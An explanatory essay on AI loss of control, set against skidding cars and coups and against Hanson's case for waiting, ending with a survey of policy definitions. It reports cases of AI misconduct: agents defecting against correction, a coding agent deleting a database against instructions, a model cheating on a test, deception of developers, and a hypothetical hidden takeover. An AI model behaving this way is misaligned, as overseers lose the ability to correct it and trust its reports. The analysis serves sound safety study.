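# Loss of control of AI systems, compared with vehicle crashes and coups

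## What it means to lose control of a system

Loss of control means that the person or body meant to direct a system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. People have long used the phrase for vehicles, aircraft and armed forces. In recent years researchers, companies and governments have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to describe a future in which capable AI systems act outside human oversight. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) compared that prospect to a driver losing control of a car and to an army or firm whose managers stop answering to the government or the owners.

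A driver steers left into a bend on a wet road, but the front tyres have lost their grip and the car carries straight on towards the verge. For a second or two, turning the wheel makes no difference to where the car goes. The driver is the operator, the person meant to direct the system, and intends to stay in the lane.

Suppose a government orders a brigade to leave the capital and return to barracks. The commander acknowledges the order but keeps the troops where they are. Like the driver on the wet road, the government is an operator whose intent no longer makes a difference. But an army consists of people, who have some freedom in how they carry out an order and whether they carry it out at all. Social scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal, and the party that carries it out with some discretion the agent. The government is a principal and the commander is its agent.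 The driver has no agent, because a car has no discretion.

### What control requires

Much of the writing on AI loss of control does not define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it using ideas from management, control engineering and cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then achieve them reliably. The goals must also be ones that would not come about by themselves. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whether or not anyone makes it a goal, and a lottery winner does not control the draw. The paper leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, so two careful observers may disagree about whether a particular driver was in control.

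Control in this sense has four requirements. The first is that the operator can set goals and change them. A driver who has a heart attack at the wheel can do neither. A tourist who meets heavy traffic while driving to the airport, and refuses to try another road or book a later flight, loses the whole holiday even though the steering and brakes work. Similarly, a government cannot direct its army if it cannot convene or is deadlocked. The troops may be loyal and well supplied, but they have no orders to carry out.

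The operator also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it. Chin and colleagues use a truck driver to show how each step can fail. Low sun can blind him so that he cannot sense the road. If he is drunk or exhausted, he can see an obstacle and still not decide to avoid it. He can also see it and decide correctly, but the brakes fail. The car in the wet bend is a failure of this last kind, because the driver sees and judges well but his action has no effect. An army's loop runs through reports, headquarters and orders. It breaks when reports arrive out of date, when a commander under surprise attack freezes when faced with too many options, or when an order does not reach the unit.

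A loop can work as designed and still be too weak for its surroundings. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the name requisite variety to what such a loop lacks: enough different responses to meet the disturbances that arise. The reasoning is simple, as Principia Cybernetica explains in *The Law of Requisite Variety*. If a regulator (a driver, say, or a thermostat) reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results follow, and regulation is imperfect. Ashby's law puts a lower limit on what gets through:

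V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the part of the disturbance variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a car's suspension absorbs small bumps. V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcomes the operator cares about. If variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, an operator who wants a single outcome but faces eight kinds of disturbance with two responses and no buffering is left with at least four possible outcomes.

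Ice can make a driver lose control because it brings new disturbances and makes the usual responses, hard braking and sharp steering, less effective. Chin and colleagues give a military example of a missile defence that can shoot down any single missile but cannot stop a thousand at once. They also argue that what matters is what a system will do, not what it can do. In 2014, for example, the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so when an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians even though it had its own aircraft.

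The remaining requirement is that the goals of a system's parts contribute to the goal of the whole, or at least do not jeopardise it. A car's parts have no goals that could conflict with the driver's, so a delivery company with a truck and a hired driver is a better example here. If the driver takes the truck over the state line and steals both it and its load, the company fails to deliver because the driver is pursuing a different goal, even though nothing has broken. A badly chosen incentive can have a similar effect. If the company pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, a driver can scan each parcel there and keep it. The commander who holds the brigade in the capital fails the government in the same way that the driver who steals the truck fails the company. Scholars call such a divergence of interests between principal and agent the principal-agent problem.

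Variety and alignment often conflict. A driver who is free to choose the route can get around a closed road, and a commander with wide discretion can respond to a surprise attack without waiting for a reply from the capital. The same freedom also allows them to do things their principals don't want. Chin and colleagues hold that an operator has to keep adjusting the balance between the two, since strictly enforcing alignment removes the adaptability a system needs. A government could make disobedience very hard by forbidding its officers to move without permission, but its army would then be of little use in a war.

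One failure can also have several explanations, depending on the question asked. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on an unusually cold morning. An engineer can call that insufficient variety, because the seal could not cope with the temperature. Someone who asks why NASA launched that morning will find a conflict of goals, between launching often and launching safely. Both explanations are true, and they lead to different remedies.

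### Whose control, and at what level

A thief who steals a company's truck can control it well enough to achieve his goals. Only the company has lost control. Similarly, a general who seizes power gains the control that the government loses. "They lost control of the army" is therefore incomplete unless it is clear who "they" are.

Control does not always pass from one party to another, however. When the car slides across the wet road, the driver loses control and nobody else gains it. Chin and colleagues conclude from this that people can lose control because an AI system disrupts something they depend on, without the AI system gaining control of anything.

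Control also comes in levels. A truck driver who skids may recover and arrive safely. If the truck ends up in a ditch, the company can send another and still deliver most of its parcels, but it could not do so if an earthquake stopped most of its drivers at once. Chin and colleagues express this with a function f(g, s), which is "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An operator is in control of goal g if f(g, s) is "yes" for some available system s. Whether an operator is in control of one goal does not determine whether it is in control of another, even when the second is a sub-goal of the first. A government that has lost control of one brigade may still be able to defend the capital with the others.

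The sinking of the Titanic shows how a failure spreads from one level to the next. The ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York if the iceberg had opened only four watertight compartments, but it opened five. After the crew had lost the ship, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation could still have saved the passengers, but that level failed too, and well over half of the people on board died.

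The drawback of this way of thinking is its breadth. By Chin and colleagues' own account, a person who misses a train and a government that loses an election have each lost some control. A term that covers both a missed train and a military takeover is not very informative without details of how much harm followed and whether anyone could undo it. Most of the definitions that governments and AI companies use are stricter.

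### Losing the AI system and losing what people care about

Most writers on AI loss of control mean that an AI system's developers or users can no longer constrain what it does. Chin and colleagues are more concerned with whether people keep control of what they ultimately want, such as a reliable supply of food. People can lose either kind of control without losing the other, though writers often assume that losing control of the system means losing both.

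Hanson describes a case in which only the AI system is out of control. A taxi firm uses an AI to schedule its cars, and the AI stops sending them to where passengers are waiting. The firm would notice quickly and could then replace the AI. It would have lost control of the scheduler, but after a brief disruption it could still move passengers. This depends on the firm noticing the problem and having something to replace the scheduler with.

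The reverse happened on a small scale at the payments company Klarna. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it let its workforce shrink. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. The assistant had stayed under human direction, but Klarna had given up some of its capacity to deal with customers and realized this only afterwards. Chin and colleagues also cite a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose detection rate for precancerous growths fell after continuous use of AI, even though the software did what they asked of it.

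Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the two losses are not always separate. If an AI system could undermine human oversight completely, no amount of care over hospitals, companies or food supplies would preserve people's ability to achieve their goals. How separate the two losses are therefore depends on how capable the AI system is and how much it can reach.

### Whether there was any control to lose

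The engineer Edward Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, answers his title's question with "no", because "we can't lose what we don't have". He questions who "we" could be, and finds it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. He compares directing technology to driving a car while the map changes, because every turn alters the ground ahead. In his view, engineers are closer to sources of mutation in an evolutionary process than to the top-down designers they like to think they are, and their tools and users shape the result more than their decisions do. He borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea shapes the fishing boats of Brittany, since bad boats sink and nobody copies them. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, adds that making every deliberate design decision ethically would give little assurance about the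 outcome.

Chin and colleagues mention the objection but answer it only indirectly, through their account of control. They argue that nobody has or needs absolute control. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the flock without commanding each sheep. Humanity as a whole can also complete a control loop, as it did when scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Lee reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks that people can nudge technology through incentives and penalties, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If the tanker ends up where the people nudging it wanted, they had control in Chin and colleagues' sense. Lee's argument is strongest against the belief that somebody is steering technology in general. It doesn't apply to the driver in the bend or the taxi firm, who clearly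 had control to lose.

A more radical view is that outsiders cannot control a complex social system at all. Chin and colleagues discuss a version by Watson and Brezovec, who regard political systems and public debate as self-reproducing, more like turbulent ecologies than machines. Watson and Brezovec argue that an outsider can disturb such a system but never command it, and should aim for "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that the recommended methods, such as observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it, closely resemble what they call indirect control. The delivery company uses this kind of control when it pays drivers a bonus instead of supervising them from the cab. Chin and colleagues see the dispute as mostly one of framing, but they keep the word "control" because without it nobody could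 distinguish a government that can still steer its army, however imperfectly, from one that cannot.

### Accident, defection and overreach

The skidding car and the disobedient brigade both leave an operator unable to direct a system, but they call for different responses. An observer can tell such failures apart by what the system does, especially when someone tries to correct it. This avoids having to decide whether software wants anything in the way a commander does. Chin and colleagues take the same approach to goals, which they define by function. People say that a corporation wants to increase shareholder value without supposing that it is conscious, and an AI system can likewise count as having goals if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed.

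An accident is a control failure in which nothing in the system works against correction. A skid is an accident in this sense, even though braking hard when the rear wheels slide out in a corner may turn the slide into a full spin. The tyres respond to the brakes in the same way every time, so a driver can learn how they respond and use that knowledge, and the car will not change its behaviour as a result.

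Defection is a control failure in which an agent works against its principal and adapts to attempts at correction. The main human example is a coup. If the government cuts off a rebel brigade's fuel, the commander may seize a depot, and if it sends someone to replace him, he may arrest the replacement. Each remedy changes the problem, so a method that worked last time may fail next time.

Overreach is exceeding one's authority in order to complete an assigned task. For example, an officer ordered to destroy an enemy unit pursues it across a border that the government had told him not to cross, or a software agent told to clear an error deletes a database it had no permission to touch. Overreach differs from defection because the agent is still pursuing the principal's task, and from an accident because that pursuit produces the breach. If the officer turns back when the government recalls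 him, he has overreached. If he switches off his radio so that no recall can reach him, his behaviour becomes defection, even if he still means to win the government's war.

To find out whether a system is out of control, someone has to try to correct it and record what happens, because an agent that nobody has tried to correct has had no occasion to resist. This doesn't require a view on whether a machine has intentions or experiences. A brigade that stays in the capital because its order to leave arrived garbled looks, for the first hour, much like one that stays to bring down the government. The government has to send the order again and watch what the brigade does to tell the two apart.

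## Whether to specify control failures now or wait for detail

A government can test its control of an existing brigade by repeating an order, but nobody can run that test on an AI system that hasn't been built. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson treated this as a reason to put off most of the work. He argued that people who plan for control failures before they have seen the systems will know too little to plan well, and that they will do better later, with more knowledge and money.

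### The case for waiting

Hanson starts from the forecast that AI will spread much as energy and transport technologies did, with many competing suppliers selling systems of similar ability at similar prices. He expects the systems to improve gradually, and no faster than customers can find uses for them. He also expects the average system to be about as specialised as a human worker is now, and people to deal with most problems as they appear.

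Hanson expects competition to limit the harm. People mostly help and hurt each other through relations such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and he expects AI systems to do the same as they take over human roles. A tenant can leave a bad landlord, and an army has to reckon with other armies. An AI system might be cleverer than any person, but it would face rival AI systems, and people would have AI advisers. He adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than individuals, and that people do not seem much worse off for it.

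Hanson is equally calm about loss of control. A taxi firm can replace a bad scheduler. An AI system that runs a whole firm or an army would be harder to remove, and Hanson concedes that it might do substantial damage before investors or a government could cut off its supplies. But owners and governments have long lived with the possibility of coups, and he thinks their usual methods of handling it are mostly enough. He also sees little danger to outsiders, since one firm's owners lose little when another firm's managers stop obeying their own owners. For runaway cars, planes and nuclear plants, which can hurt bystanders, he relies on liability and insurance.

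Hanson gives two further reasons to wait. Controlling a system has usually depended on detailed knowledge of how it does concrete tasks, and nobody has that knowledge far in advance. Money invested now will also pay for more analysis later than it would today. Someone who rejects his optimism about coups could still accept both reasons.

He had explained the point about detail at more length in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He asked his interviewers to imagine asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. He said it would have been absurd to found a field of study for nuclear war then, because a field is worth building only shortly before someone needs it. In his everyday example, cars, engineers can wait for real crashes and learn from them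 because each crash is small and local and kills few people.

Hanson thought people should sometimes act before a failure happens. The builders of a large nuclear plant go through its design and ask what would follow if a strut broke, a pipe burst, or two parts failed together. They then change the design to remove the worst outcomes. Most of the failures they imagine never happen. But they are working from a specific design, and Hanson told AI Impacts that people almost never do this kind of analysis on a sparse, abstract description. Waiting for detail therefore doesn't require waiting for an accident, because engineers with a finished design have the detail before anything goes wrong.

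He did not want early work to stop altogether, either. He said someone should always be asking whether it is time to start, and that ten to a hundred people might be enough. He proposed a tracking system to show when everyone else should start. He also feared that warning about AI too early could make people slower to respond when the danger is real. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and the public has learned to ignore them.

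### The exception Hanson allows

Hanson would agree to early work if AI progress were very "lumpy", meaning that it came in a few large jumps. His former co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky described the extreme case, which both men call "foom". In it, one system suddenly gains general abilities so great that it can overpower everyone else, while ordinary computers are still improving slowly. Hanson said that if this is how it will happen, people have to act beforehand, and soon, because they can't tell when it will happen.

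He illustrated this with a calculation. Suppose that human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it will arrive in one unpredictable jump, the chance is about 1 in 200 in any year, including the next, which Hanson thought high enough to justify doing something. If it will instead take a great many small advances, with the same average, the lucky and unlucky ones largely cancel out. The date might then move by 10% in either direction, so the chance of arrival next year is close to zero and does not justify acting yet.

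Hanson thought the jump unlikely because innovation has rarely come in jumps. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. A record of the best locomotives since about 1800 shows fairly smooth improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a jump, but one in line with the previous seventy years of computing. In his years as an AI researcher, he had also noticed that a system's architecture, its overall plan, mattered less than the labour people put into making it work. He said he would change his mind if there were evidence that a better architecture makes a system ten or a hundred times better, rather than 10% better.

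This evidence is indirect, because citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which is a poor guide to how much a system's abilities grew. Hanson also acknowledges in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that local jumps are common and add up to smooth change only over a wider area. That is reassuring about the world economy, but less so for a company whose own agent has just become much more capable with an update, since the company has to control that particular agent.

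Some critics also argue that AI could be dangerous without a sudden jump in its abilities. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that plenty of people expect smooth progress and still worry about AI coups. In his scenario, chatbots become capable planners around 2027 and gain influence slowly, then faster as AI speeds up research, until a coalition of AI systems determines the world's direction. Hanson could believe that AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against people.

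When another reader of the essay said that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few decades, Hanson replied that this would justify acting now only if there were something useful to do, and if doing it were better than investing the money and spending it once concrete problems appear. This is the most durable part of his argument because it doesn't depend on a forecast of when AI will arrive.

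### Whether the first failure leaves a second chance

Hanson restated his position in 2023 using the example of people in the year 1500, who could have done little to work out how to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, accepts that the comparison is fair in one respect, because control is complicated and present knowledge of how to control AI is very inadequate. But he thinks it omits what matters most. He argues that the future system would probably be more intelligent than a hundred geniuses thinking at a hundred times human speed, and that humanity would probably die out if it appeared before people were good at controlling it. He thinks all this is likely to happen within a decade or two, whereas someone in 1500 who did nothing about nuclear weapons left others more than four centuries to take up the problem.

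In the comments, Hanson objected that Shapira was assuming what he needed to explain. An AI system would far surpass all others only after it had grown, so its superiority could not be the reason its owners failed to notice the growth. Another commenter answered that ordinary negligence would be enough to explain this, since developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities, had no mechanism to halt a training run that crossed a threshold, and often released models without testing them thoroughly. Hanson replied that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began to leave. The commenter responded that firms struggle to trace lost revenue to any one fault, and that an AI system preparing a takeover would hardly drive customers away before it had succeeded.

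The commenter has the better argument here. Monitoring revenue works well for detecting accidents, such as a scheduler that strands passengers, but not for detecting defection, because a defecting agent can keep serving customers well until it is ready to stop.

Waiting for detail makes sense only if people can notice and survive the early failures. Car crashes meet both conditions, since most leave other drivers unharmed and all leave a wreck. People can't learn from a failure they don't notice, and they learn from a catastrophe too late to prevent it. Like Hanson, the economist Roger Myerson compares AI with past technologies, but he is less willing to wait. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people must try to understand AI's possible effects now, or they may discover the harm only when they can no longer avert it.

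Hanson and Shapira also disagree about how much time people would have to learn. Hanson estimated from the pace of earlier economic transformations that the transition to an AI-dominated economy would take roughly a decade, long enough for standard testing to reveal problems. Shapira asked why that trend should apply, since nobody would use the history of economic growth to predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York when the physics of the bomb is a better guide. Hanson answered that Shapira offered only uncertainty, with no other basis for estimating the speed. Both objections have merit, because past trends cannot rule out a new mechanism, and showing that one is possible does not establish how likely it is.

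In The Blaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson expects that once human-level AI is as cheap to rent as human workers, the world will change more in five years than in the previous three hundred. The economy could double every few months, because factories could then produce their own workforce. If it doubled every six months, it would grow a thousandfold in the time a regulator took to learn from a failure, if that took five years. So even on Hanson's view, people would need to do much of their learning before AI becomes that cheap.

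### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the chance of a second try. Suppose a company expects one of its AI agents to get out of control in ten years. All figures are in millions of dollars. The company can spend 100 on prevention now, or it can wait for the failure and let that show its engineers what to fix. A recoverable failure costs 80, including the repair. An unrecoverable one costs 10,000. If p is the chance that the first failure is unrecoverable, the expected cost of waiting is:

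W = 80(1 − p) + 10,000p

Acting now costs more than 100, because the company could have invested the money. At 5% a year it would have grown to 163. The engineers also know very little about an agent that is ten years away, so suppose their work has only a one-in-five chance of preventing the failure. In the other four cases the company faces the same expected cost as if it had waited. The expected cost of acting early is therefore:

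E = 163 + 0.8W

The company could also start once it has a design, as the builders of a nuclear plant do. Suppose the design is ready two years before the failure would occur. With interest, the 100 then comes to only 110, and the engineers' chance of success rises to one in two because they can study an actual design. The expected cost is 110 + 0.5W.

| Chance that the first failure is unrecoverable | Wait for the failure | Act now on vague knowledge | Act once there is a design |
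|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 227 | 150 |
| 5% | 576 | 624 | 398 |
| 10% | 1,072 | 1,021 | 646 |
| 20% | 2,064 | 1,814 | 1,142 |

If every failure is recoverable, as with most car crashes, waiting is the best option. Acting now becomes better than waiting when p reaches about 7.4%, even though early work fails four times in five. Acting on a design becomes better than waiting at a much lower value of p, about 1.4%.

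Hanson's demand for "something useful" to do now also matters in this calculation, because the result depends on how likely early work is to succeed. If its chance of success were one in fifty instead of one in five, p would have to exceed 81% for the work to pay. The time until the failure matters too. If the failure were a hundred years away, 100 invested at 5% would grow to more than 13,000, which is more than the worst loss, so acting now could never pay. If it were three years away, acting now would pay once p exceeded 5%.

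The example overstates the benefit of waiting because it holds the loss at 10,000 however long the company waits. A growing economy has more to lose each year, and if the possible loss grows as fast as the investment, the gain from saving disappears. The company also needs a design before the failure happens. If an agent's abilities jump unexpectedly, the company may not have time to produce one, which is why much of Hanson's case depends on gradual progress.

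### AI as normal technology

The recent work closest to Hanson's view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that its effects will take decades because someone has to turn each new method into products and organisations then have to change how they work. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines, and the gains did not appear in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

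Narayanan and Kapoor also expect small failures to come before large ones, because organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done lesser work reliably. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that took instructions so literally would never be put in charge of a factory.

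One of their own examples shows the limits of such testing. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool used information that depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Use in hospitals exposed this error, but use doesn't always expose errors. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute which social harms to blame on social media feeds. The conditions that make it safe to wait for detail about car crashes may hold for some uses of AI and not for others.

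The sequence of tests would fail to catch a system that behaves well under evaluation and does harm once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a model's internals. They say that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on investment in the tools, which is a reason to start building the tools early. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so it doesn't address Hanson's comparison with armies.

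They disagree with Hanson about what to do in the meantime. They recommend measures that do not depend on knowing the exact failure, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and fitting circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question, as further observations did for an asteroid that astronomers had given a 2% chance of hitting the earth. In the worked example, such research would be money spent on finding out p, and it could be worth funding before anyone knows how to prevent the failure.

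The Stanford economist Charles Jones also expects slow change without recommending delay. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) argues that growth may take decades to accelerate because tasks that people still do slowly hold back the gains from those that machines do fast. But he takes catastrophic risks seriously and argues for spending money to reduce them. He finished the article before taking leave from Stanford to work for the AI company Anthropic.

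### How the argument stands in late 2026

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. Bergal, one of his interviewers, thought this long timeline explained much of his disagreement with people who worry about AI risk (*Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, 2019). The forecast now looks much less plausible. Hanson based it partly on the views of experienced AI researchers, who he said agreed that human-level AI was not close. He said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who disagreed. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that by November 2026 many well-informed people, including AI pioneers, took seriously the view that AI would automate most AI research within a few years.

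Opinion about current systems has also changed quickly. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were shaking his profession. One programmer's change of mind is weak evidence about the economy, but it counts against the assumption that AI abilities will grow no faster than customers can put them to use.

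Hanson wrote in 2022 that people had only vague ideas of what more important AI systems would look like. People now have examples. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real cafe and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. These are small versions of the AI-run firm Hanson imagined. An engineer can check such a manager's powers one at a time, as the builders of a nuclear plant check its pipes, and ask what would happen if it paid the wrong supplier or ignored an instruction to stop ordering. Visible failures have also begun. Shortly after 80,000 Hours recorded the episode in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

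Part of Hanson's forecast may still prove right, because adoption of AI could be slow. According to 80,000 Hours, one of the largest open questions about AI timelines is how well AI systems will cope with messy real-world work, as opposed to tidy, well-defined tasks. But slow adoption is no reason to delay work on agents that companies already use. The details of those agents are known, and money saved for later work on them has little time left to grow, so Hanson's own reasoning now favours specifying their failures. His objection to abstract planning still applies to systems that nobody has designed. For those systems, early work is most likely to be useful if it fits many possible designs, as limits on access and reliable ways to stop a system do.

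## Defining who has lost control of what, and how badly

Specifying the failures of today's AI agents first requires deciding which failures count as losing control. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that there is still no generally agreed definition. Five prominent definitions differ on who loses control, what they lose control of, whether harm has to follow, and whether recovery has to be impossible.

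Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, looked at how several older industries use the phrase "loss of control". For cars, it can mean that the vehicle turns about its vertical axis (yaws) and leaves the driver's intended path. Nuclear regulators use it both for a runaway chain reaction and for radioactive material that has gone missing. In defence, it can mean that an enemy has gained control of a weapon or that secret information has leaked. Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings transfer poorly to AI, because no other industry has had to allow for a system that might itself cause the loss of control. An army in a coup would be such a system, but none of the defence uses they list concerns troops who disobey.

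### Five definitions

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety section applies to companies that make the most advanced models. Loss of control is one of four risks these companies must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote the Code's full definition in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. The definition covers the risk that humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists possible sources, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking. It concerns control of a model, not the product built around it, and doesn't specify which humans lose control. Because of the "or", losing any one of the three abilities is enough. The definition doesn't mention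 actual harm or recovery.

Harm enters the definition indirectly, through a recital in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that contains the definition. Under the recital, companies unsure how to interpret the list of risks should consider how probable and severe the harm is, and what the AI Act means by "systemic risk". The wording could also change. The Commission published the Code in July 2025, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Commission's AI Office may also issue guidance on what the Code's concepts mean.

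The International AI Safety Report, the work of more than 100 experts, defines loss of control much more narrowly. Its 2025 edition described AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), instead says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Stix and colleagues had asked whether the old wording covered cases where recovery is possible but very expensive, and the new wording includes them. The 2025 Singapore Consensus, another statement by an international group of experts, also used the older phrase. Its update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), calls for clear red lines for AI abilities and tendencies that undermine control.

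The phrase "anyone's control" excludes cases where control passes to someone else. If thieves copy a model and run it on their own servers, the developer has lost control of that copy but the thieves have gained it. The definition doesn't require harm, although Bengio and colleagues say that some experts take outcomes as severe as human extinction seriously. They treat the unintended behaviour of present-day AI as a separate problem of reliability. They also leave out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control.

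Gruetzemacher adopts the new wording and builds an emergency plan on it. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the AI system. If it would be impossible, they can only prevent the loss of control beforehand. Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against its operators, and accidental ones, which include a society so dependent on AI that it can't agree to switch it off. Bengio and colleagues would call that last case passive and exclude it, so the same wording covers different events in the two documents.

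California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, makes harm part of the definition. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The phrase doesn't specify who must lose control or whether they must be unable to regain it. A loss of control that injures one person could qualify even if the developer shuts the model down a minute later.

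The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. One of the listed causes is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which identifies the operator. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes another kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An out-of-control model that destroyed $900 million of property without injuring or deceiving anyone would probably meet neither the threshold nor the description of this incident.

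The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September, has the broadest definition. Under it, an AI system's designers or operators lose control if the system does any one of seven things: acts contrary to its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes safety constraints without authorisation, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues different goals, subverts oversight or shutdown, or behaves in any other unpredictable way that is harmful to humanity. Only the last item requires harm, and none mentions recovery.

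Read literally, the bill would count a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill would mainly set up a testing programme, so this matters less than it would in a law that punished loss of control, where it would be a serious fault. The Department of Energy would estimate how likely such scenarios are for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and testers could record a French answer separately from an evaded shutdown. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), which tracks the bill, lists no action since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced.

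Somani, Friedman and colleagues propose a definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND. They say control is lost when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Some consequence has to follow, but it need only be potentially catastrophic, so a near miss might count. The definition applies whether recovery is easy or hard. But two governments could watch the same incident and disagree about whether oversight was adequate. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a shared definition with criteria for detecting loss of control.

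A more recent definition, from the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), is clearer about which ability the operator has lost. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when a model diverges from its authorised constraints to the point that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes", even if those outcomes haven't happened yet.

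### Three cases

Three examples show the differences. Stix and colleagues discuss a model that cheats to get a high score on a test, and a coding agent that deleted a company's database after its user told it to change nothing. The table also includes an AI system that no one can shut down. Here we assume that this system also ignores instructions but has not yet hurt anyone.

| Definition | A model cheats on a test | A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | No one can shut an AI system down |
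|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
| International AI Safety Report | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered, unless it deceives the developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Not covered, unless someone is hurt or the damage is enormous | Not covered until serious harm follows, unless it deceived its developer |
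| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| RAND | Probably not covered, as little is at stake | Covered only if the consequences could be catastrophic | Covered once unintended consequences follow |

The EU wording covers the cheating and the deletion if "reliably direct" has its ordinary meaning. In both cases a user gave an instruction and could not rely on the AI to follow it. The International AI Safety Report's definition excludes both because people could easily regain control.

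Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters intended such a broad reading. They argue partly that researchers use "loss of control" to describe much larger scenarios, but this is weak evidence of what a legal text means. Their better argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. One firm's deleted database falls far short of that. The recital on interpretation also supports the narrower reading. The deletion could still matter as evidence that users can't reliably direct the model, since the Code requires companies to assess risks in advance.

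### Apollo's three degrees

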